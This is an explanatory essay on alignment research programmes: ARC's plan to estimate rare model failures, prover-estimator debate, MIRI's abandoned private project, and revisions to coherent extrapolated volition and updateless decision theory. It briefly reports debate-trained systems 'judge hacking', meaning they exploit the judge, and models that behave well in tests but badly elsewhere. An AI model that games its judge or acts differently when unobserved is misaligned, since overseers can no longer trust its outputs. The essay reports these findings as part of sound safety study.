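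An AI system may behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. If a model causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. A judge who checks one step of an obfuscated argument has the same difficulty. ARC's researchers therefore hope to study how the model works inside, estimate how often it would fail, and train it until the estimate is acceptably low.

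In *A Mike's-Eye View*, the author lists what has to work for this plan to succeed:

- Methods that estimate a network's behaviour from its internal workings. ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, such a method can on average do at least as well as sampling when the network's settings are random. It calls this the matching sampling principle, and it has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network.
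- A way to recognise the structure that training builds into a network, and to use it to correct the estimate. The author writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
- A way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, when developers have only examples of them.
- A definition of the behaviour that developers want, which the author considers the most neglected part of the plan.

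In a fifth, optional part, which is close to the diamond problem, researchers would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. The author reports that nobody has stated this hope as a precise conjecture and that ARC has mostly put it aside. ARC has not announced a solution to the 2021 problem, and its work on networks with random settings is still far from applying to an AI that guards a vault or to a chatbot. According to a summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, his team first studied rare outputs in language models and then moved to theory about simpler networks.

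*A Mike's-Eye View* also raises a difficulty similar to the one in debate. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's parameters this way, examining the finished network would not reveal how it works. ARC therefore plans to watch the network's structure form during training.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), written when Christiano returned to the centre as executive director, is the most recent official account of the programme. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. The approach rests on the assumptions that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and that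 finding such explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks, which he thinks less likely than not.

He gives ARC about a 10 per cent overall chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk from AI by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for instance from 20 to 19.6 per cent. He calls the technical bet "specific and falsifiable", and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Readers can check that prediction, which they could not do with the hopes in the 2018 preface.

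In a footnote, he also corrects his 2016 post on aligning systems built with existing methods. He is mostly proud of the post, but he now thinks he put too much weight on inventing new methods and underrated scientific understanding. He thinks such understanding should make up the large majority of alignment research, but he chose to lead a search for a new method because he believes a small share of the effort should go to the most promising new methods.

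ARC is also running a public contest to improve its estimates for simple random networks. Its blog links to a series of posts in which David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examines the obstacles to ARC's plans.

### What others did with the obstacle

Barnes and Christiano had described the obfuscated argument precisely enough for others to try to defeat it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) restates the problem in mathematical terms. An AI may reach an answer with a short calculation, while the version that a person can judge is far too long for the AI to write out. If the human version took the square of the number of steps, a calculation of a million steps would become one of a trillion. A debate therefore has to explore a few paths through the long version, using the short one as a guide, and this kind of search misses the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

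Prover-estimator debate, which researchers published in June 2025, gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones. The estimator has to say how likely each one is to be true, but not which of them is false. The prover then has to show that some of these estimates are wrong, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

In the earlier argument with 1,024 steps, one of them false, the estimator can give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true and still deny that all of them are. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong. It therefore gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

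The honest prover then faces a difficulty. Suppose all 1,024 steps are true and the estimator again says 99.9 per cent for each. Every estimate is slightly too low, and the conclusion depends on this error, but it is too small for the prover to demonstrate. The paper therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates are slightly off. Suppose the Lisbon agent claims that most April days there are sunny, because 700 of the last 1,000 were. An error of 0.1 percentage points on every day changes the total by one day, so the claim still holds.

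Under this assumption, the authors prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. They also assume that the judge is right about the smallest claims. They prove only that a good strategy for the estimator exists, so training might still fail to find it.

Barnes and Christiano had already written that people could trust arguments robust enough to survive a few flaws. The 2025 result makes this exception precise and gives a method for using it. They had also written that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments that are small or robust enough, and the new proof does not address that. One reader on LessWrong praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The reader also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading, and was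 more excited about experiments that make debate work in practice.

Others have continued both theoretical and experimental work on debate. Later posts that link to *Debate update* include the 2025 research agenda of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five lists of research questions that the institute published that August, in fields from computational complexity to cognitive science. According to its title, a research update from July 2026 found both more accurate answers from training on debates and "judge hacking", meaning that systems learned to exploit the judge.

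### Where the old posts point

Readers of the original sequence learn little of this. A copy of its contents page from September 2026 still describes amplification as "one current approach to alignment", with no link to the obfuscated arguments problem or to the report on the diamond. A copy of the preface from October 2026 still has Christiano's original claims and hopes, without a note. The only correction is his answer to the reader's question in the comments below the preface. He explains the limits, says what he still believes and links to the newer work, which makes the answer a good summary of his views as of late 2021.

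Someone answered the same question by saying they would ask Christiano how best to update the sequence. Neither page had changed nearly five years later.

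## What did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give up, and what did it tell others?

MIRI's leaders have given up two research programmes. In December 2020 they announced that a project they had begun in 2017 and kept almost entirely private had largely failed. In 2024 they parted with the researchers who worked on agent foundations, the institute's older line of theory, because they no longer expected that work to succeed in time. The main papers on agent foundations are still public, but MIRI seems never to have published what its staff tried in the private project.

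### An agent that is part of its own world

Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000, under a different name, to speed up the arrival of AI more intelligent than people. According to the history on its website, MIRI had turned to the problem of aligning such AI with human values by about 2003. From 2013 its researchers concentrated on mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The longest part of their agenda is about making an agent reliable, and the household robot can illustrate its four problems:

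- World-models. The robot is part of the house it cleans. Its picture of the house has to fit inside a computer much smaller than the house, and has to include that computer.
- Decision theory. The robot has to compare what would happen if it took each possible action, although it is a program that will take only one of them.
- Logical uncertainty. The robot has to act on guesses about calculations that it has no time to finish.
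- Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The robot may have to trust a cleverer successor whose choices it can't predict one by one.

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 Update* that solving these problems would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe AI. The aim was "deconfusion", which he described as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. As an example, he said that at ten he could not understand how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he understood it, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

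Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is a result of this sort. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. It therefore gives the statement "the trillionth digit of π is a 7" a probability of 0 or 1, even for someone who has never calculated the digit and would sensibly say 10 per cent. Garrabrant's group treated probabilities as prices for tickets that pay one dollar if a statement proves true. If a reasoner priced the 7 at 20 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader could sell a ticket on each digit, pay out 10 cents on average, and get richer without limit. The group's test for a good reasoner is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can do this while risking only a limited sum. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents unless somebody finds a quick way to predict the digits.

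The group also described a procedure that passes the test, but it is far too slow to use. Soares didn't mind, and was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements.

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them external, to assess three of MIRI's recent papers. Soares (2016) called the reviews a very valuable record and responded to them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. MIRI also published how much progress it expected in each area, for example in its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

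### The new research directions

In 2017 MIRI's leaders, increasingly worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, began a second programme alongside agent foundations. Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, in which a computer makes a huge number of small adjustments to a network's settings, each meant to improve the results. Nobody designs the resulting machinery, and it is hard to interpret. Soares thought that an AI with general abilities built this way would be too opaque to align in practice.

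The new programme drew on separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Soares described it in terms of three themes. MIRI's researchers were looking for a different basis for optimisation, as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. They were also trying to find parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, and running experiments on alignment problems deeper than any previously put into a computer environment.

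The new work involved a lot of programming, much of it in Haskell, a language that catches many errors in a program's logic before the program runs. MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer. Soares considered the focus on programming a practical advantage because good engineers could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

He wrote that nobody involved expected the research to "die soon", and that some hoped it might eventually provide a way to tackle every basic alignment problem. He also guessed that most outsiders would find nothing of practical interest in it, and said its methods would not be used for tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon.

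He gave no technical details, so readers could respond only to the themes. In comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), the LessWrong post that linked to the announcement, Charlie Steiner argued that any model able to recognise cats will be complicated, and doubted that a different type of model could avoid this. Another commenter, John Maxwell, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest value of a function and for an agent's efforts to change the world. These are reasonable doubts, and MIRI's staff may have had good answers, but nobody outside MIRI could find out.

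Soares did announce one result from his work on the new directions, a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties such as safety. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." MIRI mentioned the forthcoming paper again in its fundraising post that year, but the paper seems never to have appeared. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists posts by Soares from 2013 and 2015, and in *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024), who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, was still recruiting people to help prove tiling theorems.

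### MIRI's reasons for secrecy

Soares announced in the same post that MIRI's research was now "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning staff would keep most results inside the institute unless they explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction its journalists had yet seen to the question of how openly to publish potentially dangerous work.

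Soares feared that an insight about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and he used two examples from mathematics to explain why he couldn't tell in advance. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, which show how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, and if MIRI's insights were like that, the institute should share them widely. Probability theory alone doesn't let anyone classify pictures, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. The consequences of a deep idea can take years to appear, so he wanted to be able to delay sharing it.

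He also thought secrecy would make the research faster. Staff who worried about the consequences of an idea tended to avoid having it, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Writing for outsiders took time, and he believed they got little from it. He compared MIRI's notes to the laboratory journals of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electromagnetism by intuition, and he said most scientists could wait to learn of those discoveries until James Clerk Maxwell had turned the journals into a few equations.

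Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and would give donors less to judge it by. He said the institute would work hard to offset the harm to recruitment, but would probably bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

Alex Turner, who was then planning his dissertation on limiting an AI's impact, commented that it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights, though he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had left out newcomers. He argued that someone who might join MIRI in five years prepares by reading its work, and that even rough notes would help once the staff were sure the notes were safe to share. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a field but sensible for a group that cared only about its own progress.

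Maxwell also argued for having several independent teams, since they are unlikely to all overlook the same fatal flaw. This partly supports MIRI, because teams that don't read each other's work stay independent. But he wanted the teams to eventually combine or compare their results, and MIRI's private work has not reached that stage.

Demski (2024), who had recently lost his job as a MIRI researcher, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret work lacks the feedback that public work gets. He thought this slowed the work significantly, contrary to some views at MIRI. He added that staff had always assumed something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but it was unclear, at least to him, what that would be. Soares and Demski were both reporting impressions, Soares when the policy was new and Demski after years of working under it.

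### What "largely failed" covered

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new directions but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in a strategy update (MIRI, 2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

The project was the private research he had been most excited about, an attempt to develop workable foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. He did not know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was so hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. The work stopped partly because he thought it was moving too slowly for the time left before AI with general abilities arrived. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to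 rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

In a newsletter, MIRI put this more mildly, saying that it had made less concrete progress than expected and had decided to scale back. It did not mention that its executive director considered the project a failure.

Work on agent foundations continued, and in the same update MIRI described public work from that year that it found especially interesting. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities a reasoner considers. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

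Even so, at least one reader on LessWrong took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee answered that the institute was scaling back only the directions it had begun in 2017 and was still working on agent foundations. The reader explained that they had meant the term broadly, for any attempt to understand what agency is. This is an easy confusion, because Soares had introduced the new directions as new angles on the same sort of problem.

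### How much can outsiders learn from the failure?

Suppose that in 2020 a researcher gave even odds that somebody could build a transparent alternative to gradient descent. If it can't be done, MIRI's project was certain to fail. If it can, the project might still have failed through mistakes or lack of time. How far the news should lower the researcher's confidence depends on how likely that was:

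| Chance that MIRI fails even though the idea is workable | Chance that the idea is workable, after the news |
|---|---|
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 47% |

Outsiders can't tell which row applies. If MIRI carried out a good plan badly, the bottom row is closer to the truth and the researcher should hardly change their mind. If the work was competent, a sound theory would have been less likely to fail, so the news should change their mind more. Soares said he didn't know the cause, but he did know what his colleagues had built and where they got stuck.

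The other difficulty is that "an alternative to gradient descent" could describe many ideas, and a researcher who has one can't know whether MIRI spent three years on it or never considered it. People now risk repeating MIRI's failures, whereas Turner had worried about duplicating its successes. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that nobody could learn from the institute's mistakes, and was right about this project. By contrast, Barnes and Christiano published the obstacle that undermined their hopes for debate, in enough detail for other researchers to design a new form of debate to address it.

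In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, but about two years later he was no longer willing to make it his main work. This gave outsiders some evidence of how well MIRI's leaders could predict their own progress. It was only one forecast, but it concerned the programme he knew best.

MIRI may still have had reason to keep the work secret after it failed. An idea that doesn't help with alignment might make AI more capable, and some of the staff were still trying to rescue the work. But MIRI could probably have described the obstacle without giving away the method, such as by saying whether the programs were too slow, the mathematics didn't work, or the experiments were uninformative. Soares had said in 2018 that the institute would be better able to decide later what to share.

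MIRI seems to have made no such disclosure since. When it ran a fundraiser in December 2025, its first in six years, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of its outputs and budgets, and for examples of failed projects. Soares had foreseen this trouble with donors. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the lists were missing because the institute wanted to be free to try many unlikely things without justifying each one, not because of secrecy. As an example of a failure, the employee described an ambitious research push involving many people, which the employee considered the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated it to 2020 and 2021 but didn't say what the researchers had tried, so it may have been the project from 2017, the attempt to rescue it or something else.

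*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* is a former staff member's account of later work. Kwa joined a small team in September 2022, nearly two years after the statement about the failure. Soares loosely mentored the team, which eventually included Jeremy Gillen, whose objections later led Max Harms to revise CAST.

### Policy, and the end of the agent foundations team

After 2020 MIRI's leaders looked for a more promising plan and did not find one. They published several pessimistic assessments of the dangers of AI and a series of dialogues with other researchers. In January 2024 they announced that broad public communication and policy change were now the institute's top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that they had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development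 of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

MIRI had expected the public and policymakers to be less receptive than they were in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In the announcement, one staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term was research and that it should focus on technical work that could support regulation.

In June, MIRI (2024) reported that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it become an independent group with MIRI handling its donations, but rejected both. They praised the team's work and did not say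 that any result was wrong.

A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's June newsletter was surprised by the decision to stop supporting agent foundations. The reader argued that the point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't support research on problems that somebody will have to solve. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, and that its leaders thought it was good that agent foundations existed but had too little hope in it to keep supporting it. This reply is consistent with a judgement that the research would not succeed in time. If governments halted AI for decades, there would be more time, and the case against agent foundations would be weaker than it was in 2024.

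Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but did not publish it. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation than in one that had lost hope in their work. A network called AFFINE applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI members but received relatively little money, and someone involved in it still expected the researchers to apply for funding individually.

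Demski wrote in August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that dealing with the decision and then looking for work had taken up much of his research time that year. People inside and outside the institute had advised him to continue roughly the same research. He asked readers to support him directly, and by November he had offered to mentor a tiling project without pay from January to April 2025. He also planned to make his research more open.

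### What a reader finds at MIRI today

In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI described a communications team, a governance team and a small amount of alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares had by then published a book arguing for a stop to AI development, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website in July 2026, MIRI said that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response was to stop AI development altogether until somebody solves the alignment problem.

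The December 2020 statement meets most of the five checks, since Soares identifies the project, gives a reason, says what he still hopes for and dates his loss of hope. Readers of the older documents will find it harder to learn what happened. An undated copy of *2018 Update* has no note at the top about the outcome and still invites programmers to apply to join the project. None of the twelve comments below the LessWrong post that links to it mentions the failure.

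The history on MIRI's website also leaves out a good deal. According to the entry for 2020, the leaders lost confidence that the field, or the institute's "existing research directions", would produce results in time. The entry doesn't distinguish the private project from agent foundations, so it could give a newcomer the same mistaken impression that the employee corrected on LessWrong. The entry for 2024 covers the growth of the communications team and the start of governance work, but not the departure of the agent foundations researchers.

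## What became of coherent extrapolated volition and updateless decision theory after their authors' doubts?

Eliezer Yudkowsky still treats coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, as the ideal, but he later advised against making it the goal of the first such AI. LessWrong's wiki stated for years that he had considered CEV obsolete almost immediately, but that misreads a remark in his paper. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, wrote in 2023 that he was no longer sure it was on the right track.

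### The box with the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him.

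CEV extends this to everyone alive. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The diamond example illustrates the first condition. To illustrate the third, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. The person Fred wishes he were would be horrified by the murder, so it is not part of Fred's volition.

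"Coherent" means that the AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, though a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity may outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should not make everyone eat cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer.

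Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking people what they would like to replace it with. They might choose a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. In a message to the SL4 mailing list, he explained that the collective volition would itself decide on the AI's code, rather than being something outside the AI that the AI would try to satisfy.

### What Yudkowsky left open

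The paper says what Yudkowsky wanted from an AI and leaves out how to build one. He listed several other gaps himself.

One problem for coherent extrapolated volition is that people's wishes may not agree even after extrapolation. Yudkowsky argued that there was reason for hope because many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact, and because hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so Gandhi's and King's wishes reinforce each other. This is plausible for some conflicts, but the paper offers no evidence that it holds for most of them. If it doesn't, Yudkowsky accepted that the answer might be "humanity wants nothing in this sense", and he would not let programmers force a different one.

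A more troubling problem is that people may agree on something awful. Yudkowsky imagined that 80 per cent of humanity is selfish at heart and votes to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He called this a real possibility but refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the procedure, saying that if he wrote ten, he would get at least three wrong.

He defended the refusal with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and honestly fear making a mistake. He would advise them to consult everybody's extrapolated wishes instead of writing in their own values, so he had to follow the same advice. The argument works for someone who is unsure of his values, but it is weaker for someone who is sure that torture is wrong and can see that the procedure may permit it.

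Yudkowsky's safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it. If the judge said no, they could try a different starting procedure. Yudkowsky thought they should have about three tries, which would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future.

He also did not know whether an AI could model people accurately without its models becoming conscious, and he asked readers to raise the question again in a year. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), Dai pointed out another weakness in CEV: someone could gain influence over the outcome by making huge numbers of copies of himself. The post has 208 comments, more than any other post listed on the *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* wiki page on GreaterWrong, an alternative version of LessWrong.

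### What was obsolete

According to the older LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, "Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication in 2004," and his essay conflated two definitions. LessWrong's revision history shows the quoted sentence in the newer wiki in December 2023.

When Yudkowsky wrote "This essay is already obsolete!" in the third part of the CEV paper, he was referring to a particular confusion in his draft. He had described CEV both as a first procedure and as a "Nice Place to Live", a pleasant way for the world to work permanently, and these purposes call for different designs.

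Yudkowsky thought it made sense for a permanent arrangement to require compromise between groups that disagree, but that the same requirement in a first procedure could trap everybody, because people would have to compromise even over how to abolish it. He therefore moved his rules about how much agreement the AI needs out of the first procedure, unless they could be included without making that procedure too hard to change. He left the confusion in the final version to show that he was still working on the problem, and warned that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

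So he withdrew one set of rules but kept the idea. In the introduction, he had predicted that the text would stay current until late June, then added that it became outdated in only two days but "isn't too far from the mark". The wiki repeated that the text was outdated but left out this qualification.

Others carried the mistake further. The online encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition* says that Yudkowsky described the concept as outdated and warned against conflating it with a practical strategy for alignment, but he had described a different conflation. One forum user wrote that Yudkowsky had "disavowed" CEV, then retracted the claim after others objected. The sentence no longer appears in GreaterWrong's version of the wiki page, last edited by LessWrong's Oliver Habryka on 17 April 2026. Within eight hours of that edit, Habryka published a post arguing that even Vladimir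 Putin's CEV is probably not that bad.

### An ideal for a second AI

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of his later view in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a website of technical explanations that he helped found. LessWrong now hosts the page. He calls CEV the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence for people who are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated goal. He recommends that the first advanced AI be a "Task AGI", which carries out a limited job, such as removing the immediate danger. CEV would then determine what to do next.

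His reasons concern how hard CEV would be to build. A CEV system would pursue an open-ended mission by itself, which makes any AI harder to keep safe. Its goal refers back to itself, since people's wishes determine how the AI interprets their wishes. Even "know more" is hard to define, so developers would probably first have to build an AI that understands what they mean and then tell it to carry out CEV. He thought nobody was likely to get all this right on the first attempt, especially if advanced AI was 20 years away or less. In forum comments he has ruled out CEV entirely for a first superintelligence, because he expects developers to fail at much easier tasks.

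This is a change from 2004, when he wrote as if the first superintelligence would start with CEV. The page also treats the selfish majority differently. In the paper, he warned that adjusting the procedure to rule out such an outcome would be dangerous, and that anyone who wanted to do so might as well abandon CEV. On the Arbital page he suggests a check by the people who contributed to the project:

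1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive.
2. It extrapolates the contributors' wishes separately, and these can only approve or reject the result.
3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first step but leaves out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everybody else if they had the power.
4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes approve or reject the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

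The rule in the third step is meant to make objections self-defeating, since someone who thinks it is acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others leave him out. The paper had already included a veto, which let the programmers vote to stop the AI or leave that decision to the Last Judge. Now the contributors' extrapolated wishes decide, and from the start the procedure also includes the second attempt without the ruthless parts.

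Yudkowsky did mark one correction, in a note labelled 2023. He had relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that imaginary delegates for different views bargain with each other. In the note, he agrees with Thomas Cederborg that the proposal's starting point is dangerous, because a random delegate becomes dictator if bargaining fails, and this gives enormous power to anybody who really wants to harm others.

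Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as a good world is good, and that any other dictator would create a good world. If a good world is worth 1 and an empty one 0, the other 99 per cent can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The others would do better to give the 1 per cent every resource in the universe in exchange for a promise not to hurt them. Even if the group were half as large, the others could expect only 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, so they would accept a deal that left them with about half of what a good world offers. Yudkowsky wrote that this was more than enough reason to drop the random dictator. He added that nobody who might miss such a flaw, potentially including himself, was reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He did not say what the delegates should start from instead.

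Other people still use the idea, sometimes more loosely than Yudkowsky did. According to the wiki, "CEV" often just means what an idealised version of one person would want. A commenter on Oleg Trott's 2024 post *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"* congratulated Trott on reinventing a single-person version of CEV, and called CEV a widely considered candidate for the goal of an aligned AI.

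### The book he did set aside

Yudkowsky seems to have withdrawn an earlier work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), much more completely. It is a book-length design for an AI whose single top goal is to benefit people and which can correct its programmers' mistakes about what that means.

Years later a reader found the book linked from the institute's FAQ, saw that it looked dated, and asked on LessWrong whether it was worth reading. According to the answers in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, Yudkowsky insisted that the book was obsolete, and CEV had largely replaced it. But one commenter said that some of the institute's staff thought the book made important points that appeared nowhere else, and another recommended it to anyone who wanted to understand why Yudkowsky had proposed CEV.

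Yudkowsky told readers on his homepage to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 doubtful. That covers *Creating Friendly AI* but not the CEV paper of 2004. The title page and preface of MIRI's copy of the book have no warning, and the Alignment Forum wiki's long summary of it doesn't mention his verdict either. According to a LessWrong commenter, another of his early works, on the principles of people who hope for superintelligence, did have a big "obsolete" warning at the top.

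### Paying for a coin that fell the wrong way

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, set out updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. UDT belongs to the same area of research as the decision theory work in MIRI's agent foundations programme.

People usually make a decision in two steps. They revise their beliefs in the light of what they have seen, and then they choose the action that looks best. An agent that follows UDT skips the first step. It asks which policy would have had the best average result before any evidence came in, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the situation it is in. In symbols, it chooses the policy π with the highest value of

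Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

- w is each possible world in turn.
- P(w) is the probability that the agent gave to w at the start.
- U(w, π) is how good w turns out to be if the agent follows π.

Vladimir Nesov had described the standard test case, counterfactual mugging, on LessWrong earlier that year. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid after tails. Omega explains all this, tells you the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

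| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who updates on the coin compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses, while an agent that follows UDT compares the average payoffs of paying and refusing over both coin results and pays. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, paying is worth $5,000p − $50 on average and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − p), so paying is better whenever p is above 50.5 per cent.

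The argument for paying is that anyone who expected such an offer would want, before the toss, to be someone who pays. An agent that updates would therefore rewrite itself to pay if it could, while an agent that follows UDT has no reason to rewrite itself. The argument against paying is that you know the coin landed tails, so the $10,000 will never arrive. The disagreement is about whether an agent should care how its policy would have done in a world it now knows isn't real.

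Dai revised updateless decision theory early, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010). He considered a case where Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. His first version picked the best response to each number separately, so it could not select a plan such as "A for 1, B for 2". The corrected version chooses the whole plan at once.

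### Dai's list of open problems

In September 2023 Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He thought MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present functional decision theory, its own variant of UDT, as a clear advance. Academic philosophers might have taken more interest, he suggested, if it had said that this line of thought reveals new difficulties. The problems he listed are:

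- Selfish values. If a machine is about to copy Alice, she may gladly agree that copy 1 should give up one cake so that copy 2 gets two. After the copying, copy 1 wants its own cake. UDT avoids the conflict by assuming that agents rate whole worlds and have no special concern for themselves, but people do seem to have such a concern.
- Commitment races. When two drivers head towards each other, the one who visibly throws away the steering wheel first wins. Agents may therefore rush to commit themselves before they have thought about the other side, and two that do so will crash. It is also unclear how an agent should ignore the results of its own calculations, as it ignores the coin.
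- Reasoning about one's own place in the world, for instance when there may be several copies of oneself. UDT turns disputes about probability here into differences in preference. Dai asked whether that is right, and where the preferences would come from.
- Populations in which cooperating agents do worse than others.
- Games between several agents, which are generally more confusing under UDT than under older theories.
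- Self-knowledge. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own program and so work out how its choices relate to those of similar agents. People can't.
- The meaning of "if". An agent that can prove it will take $5 can also prove "if I take the $10 instead, I get nothing", because in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false. It needs another way to think about choices it won't make.

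Agents that follow UDT can choose the best policy available to them and still do worse than the agents UDT was supposed to improve on. Suppose a hundred agents meet in random pairs for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Ninety agents follow UDT, and the other ten follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, so they always defect. No agent can tell which theory another follows. The UDT agents all reason alike, so they compare cooperating together, which gets them an average of 3 × 89/99 or about 2.7 points each, with defecting together, which gets them 1. They cooperate, and the ten defectors average about 4.6 points.

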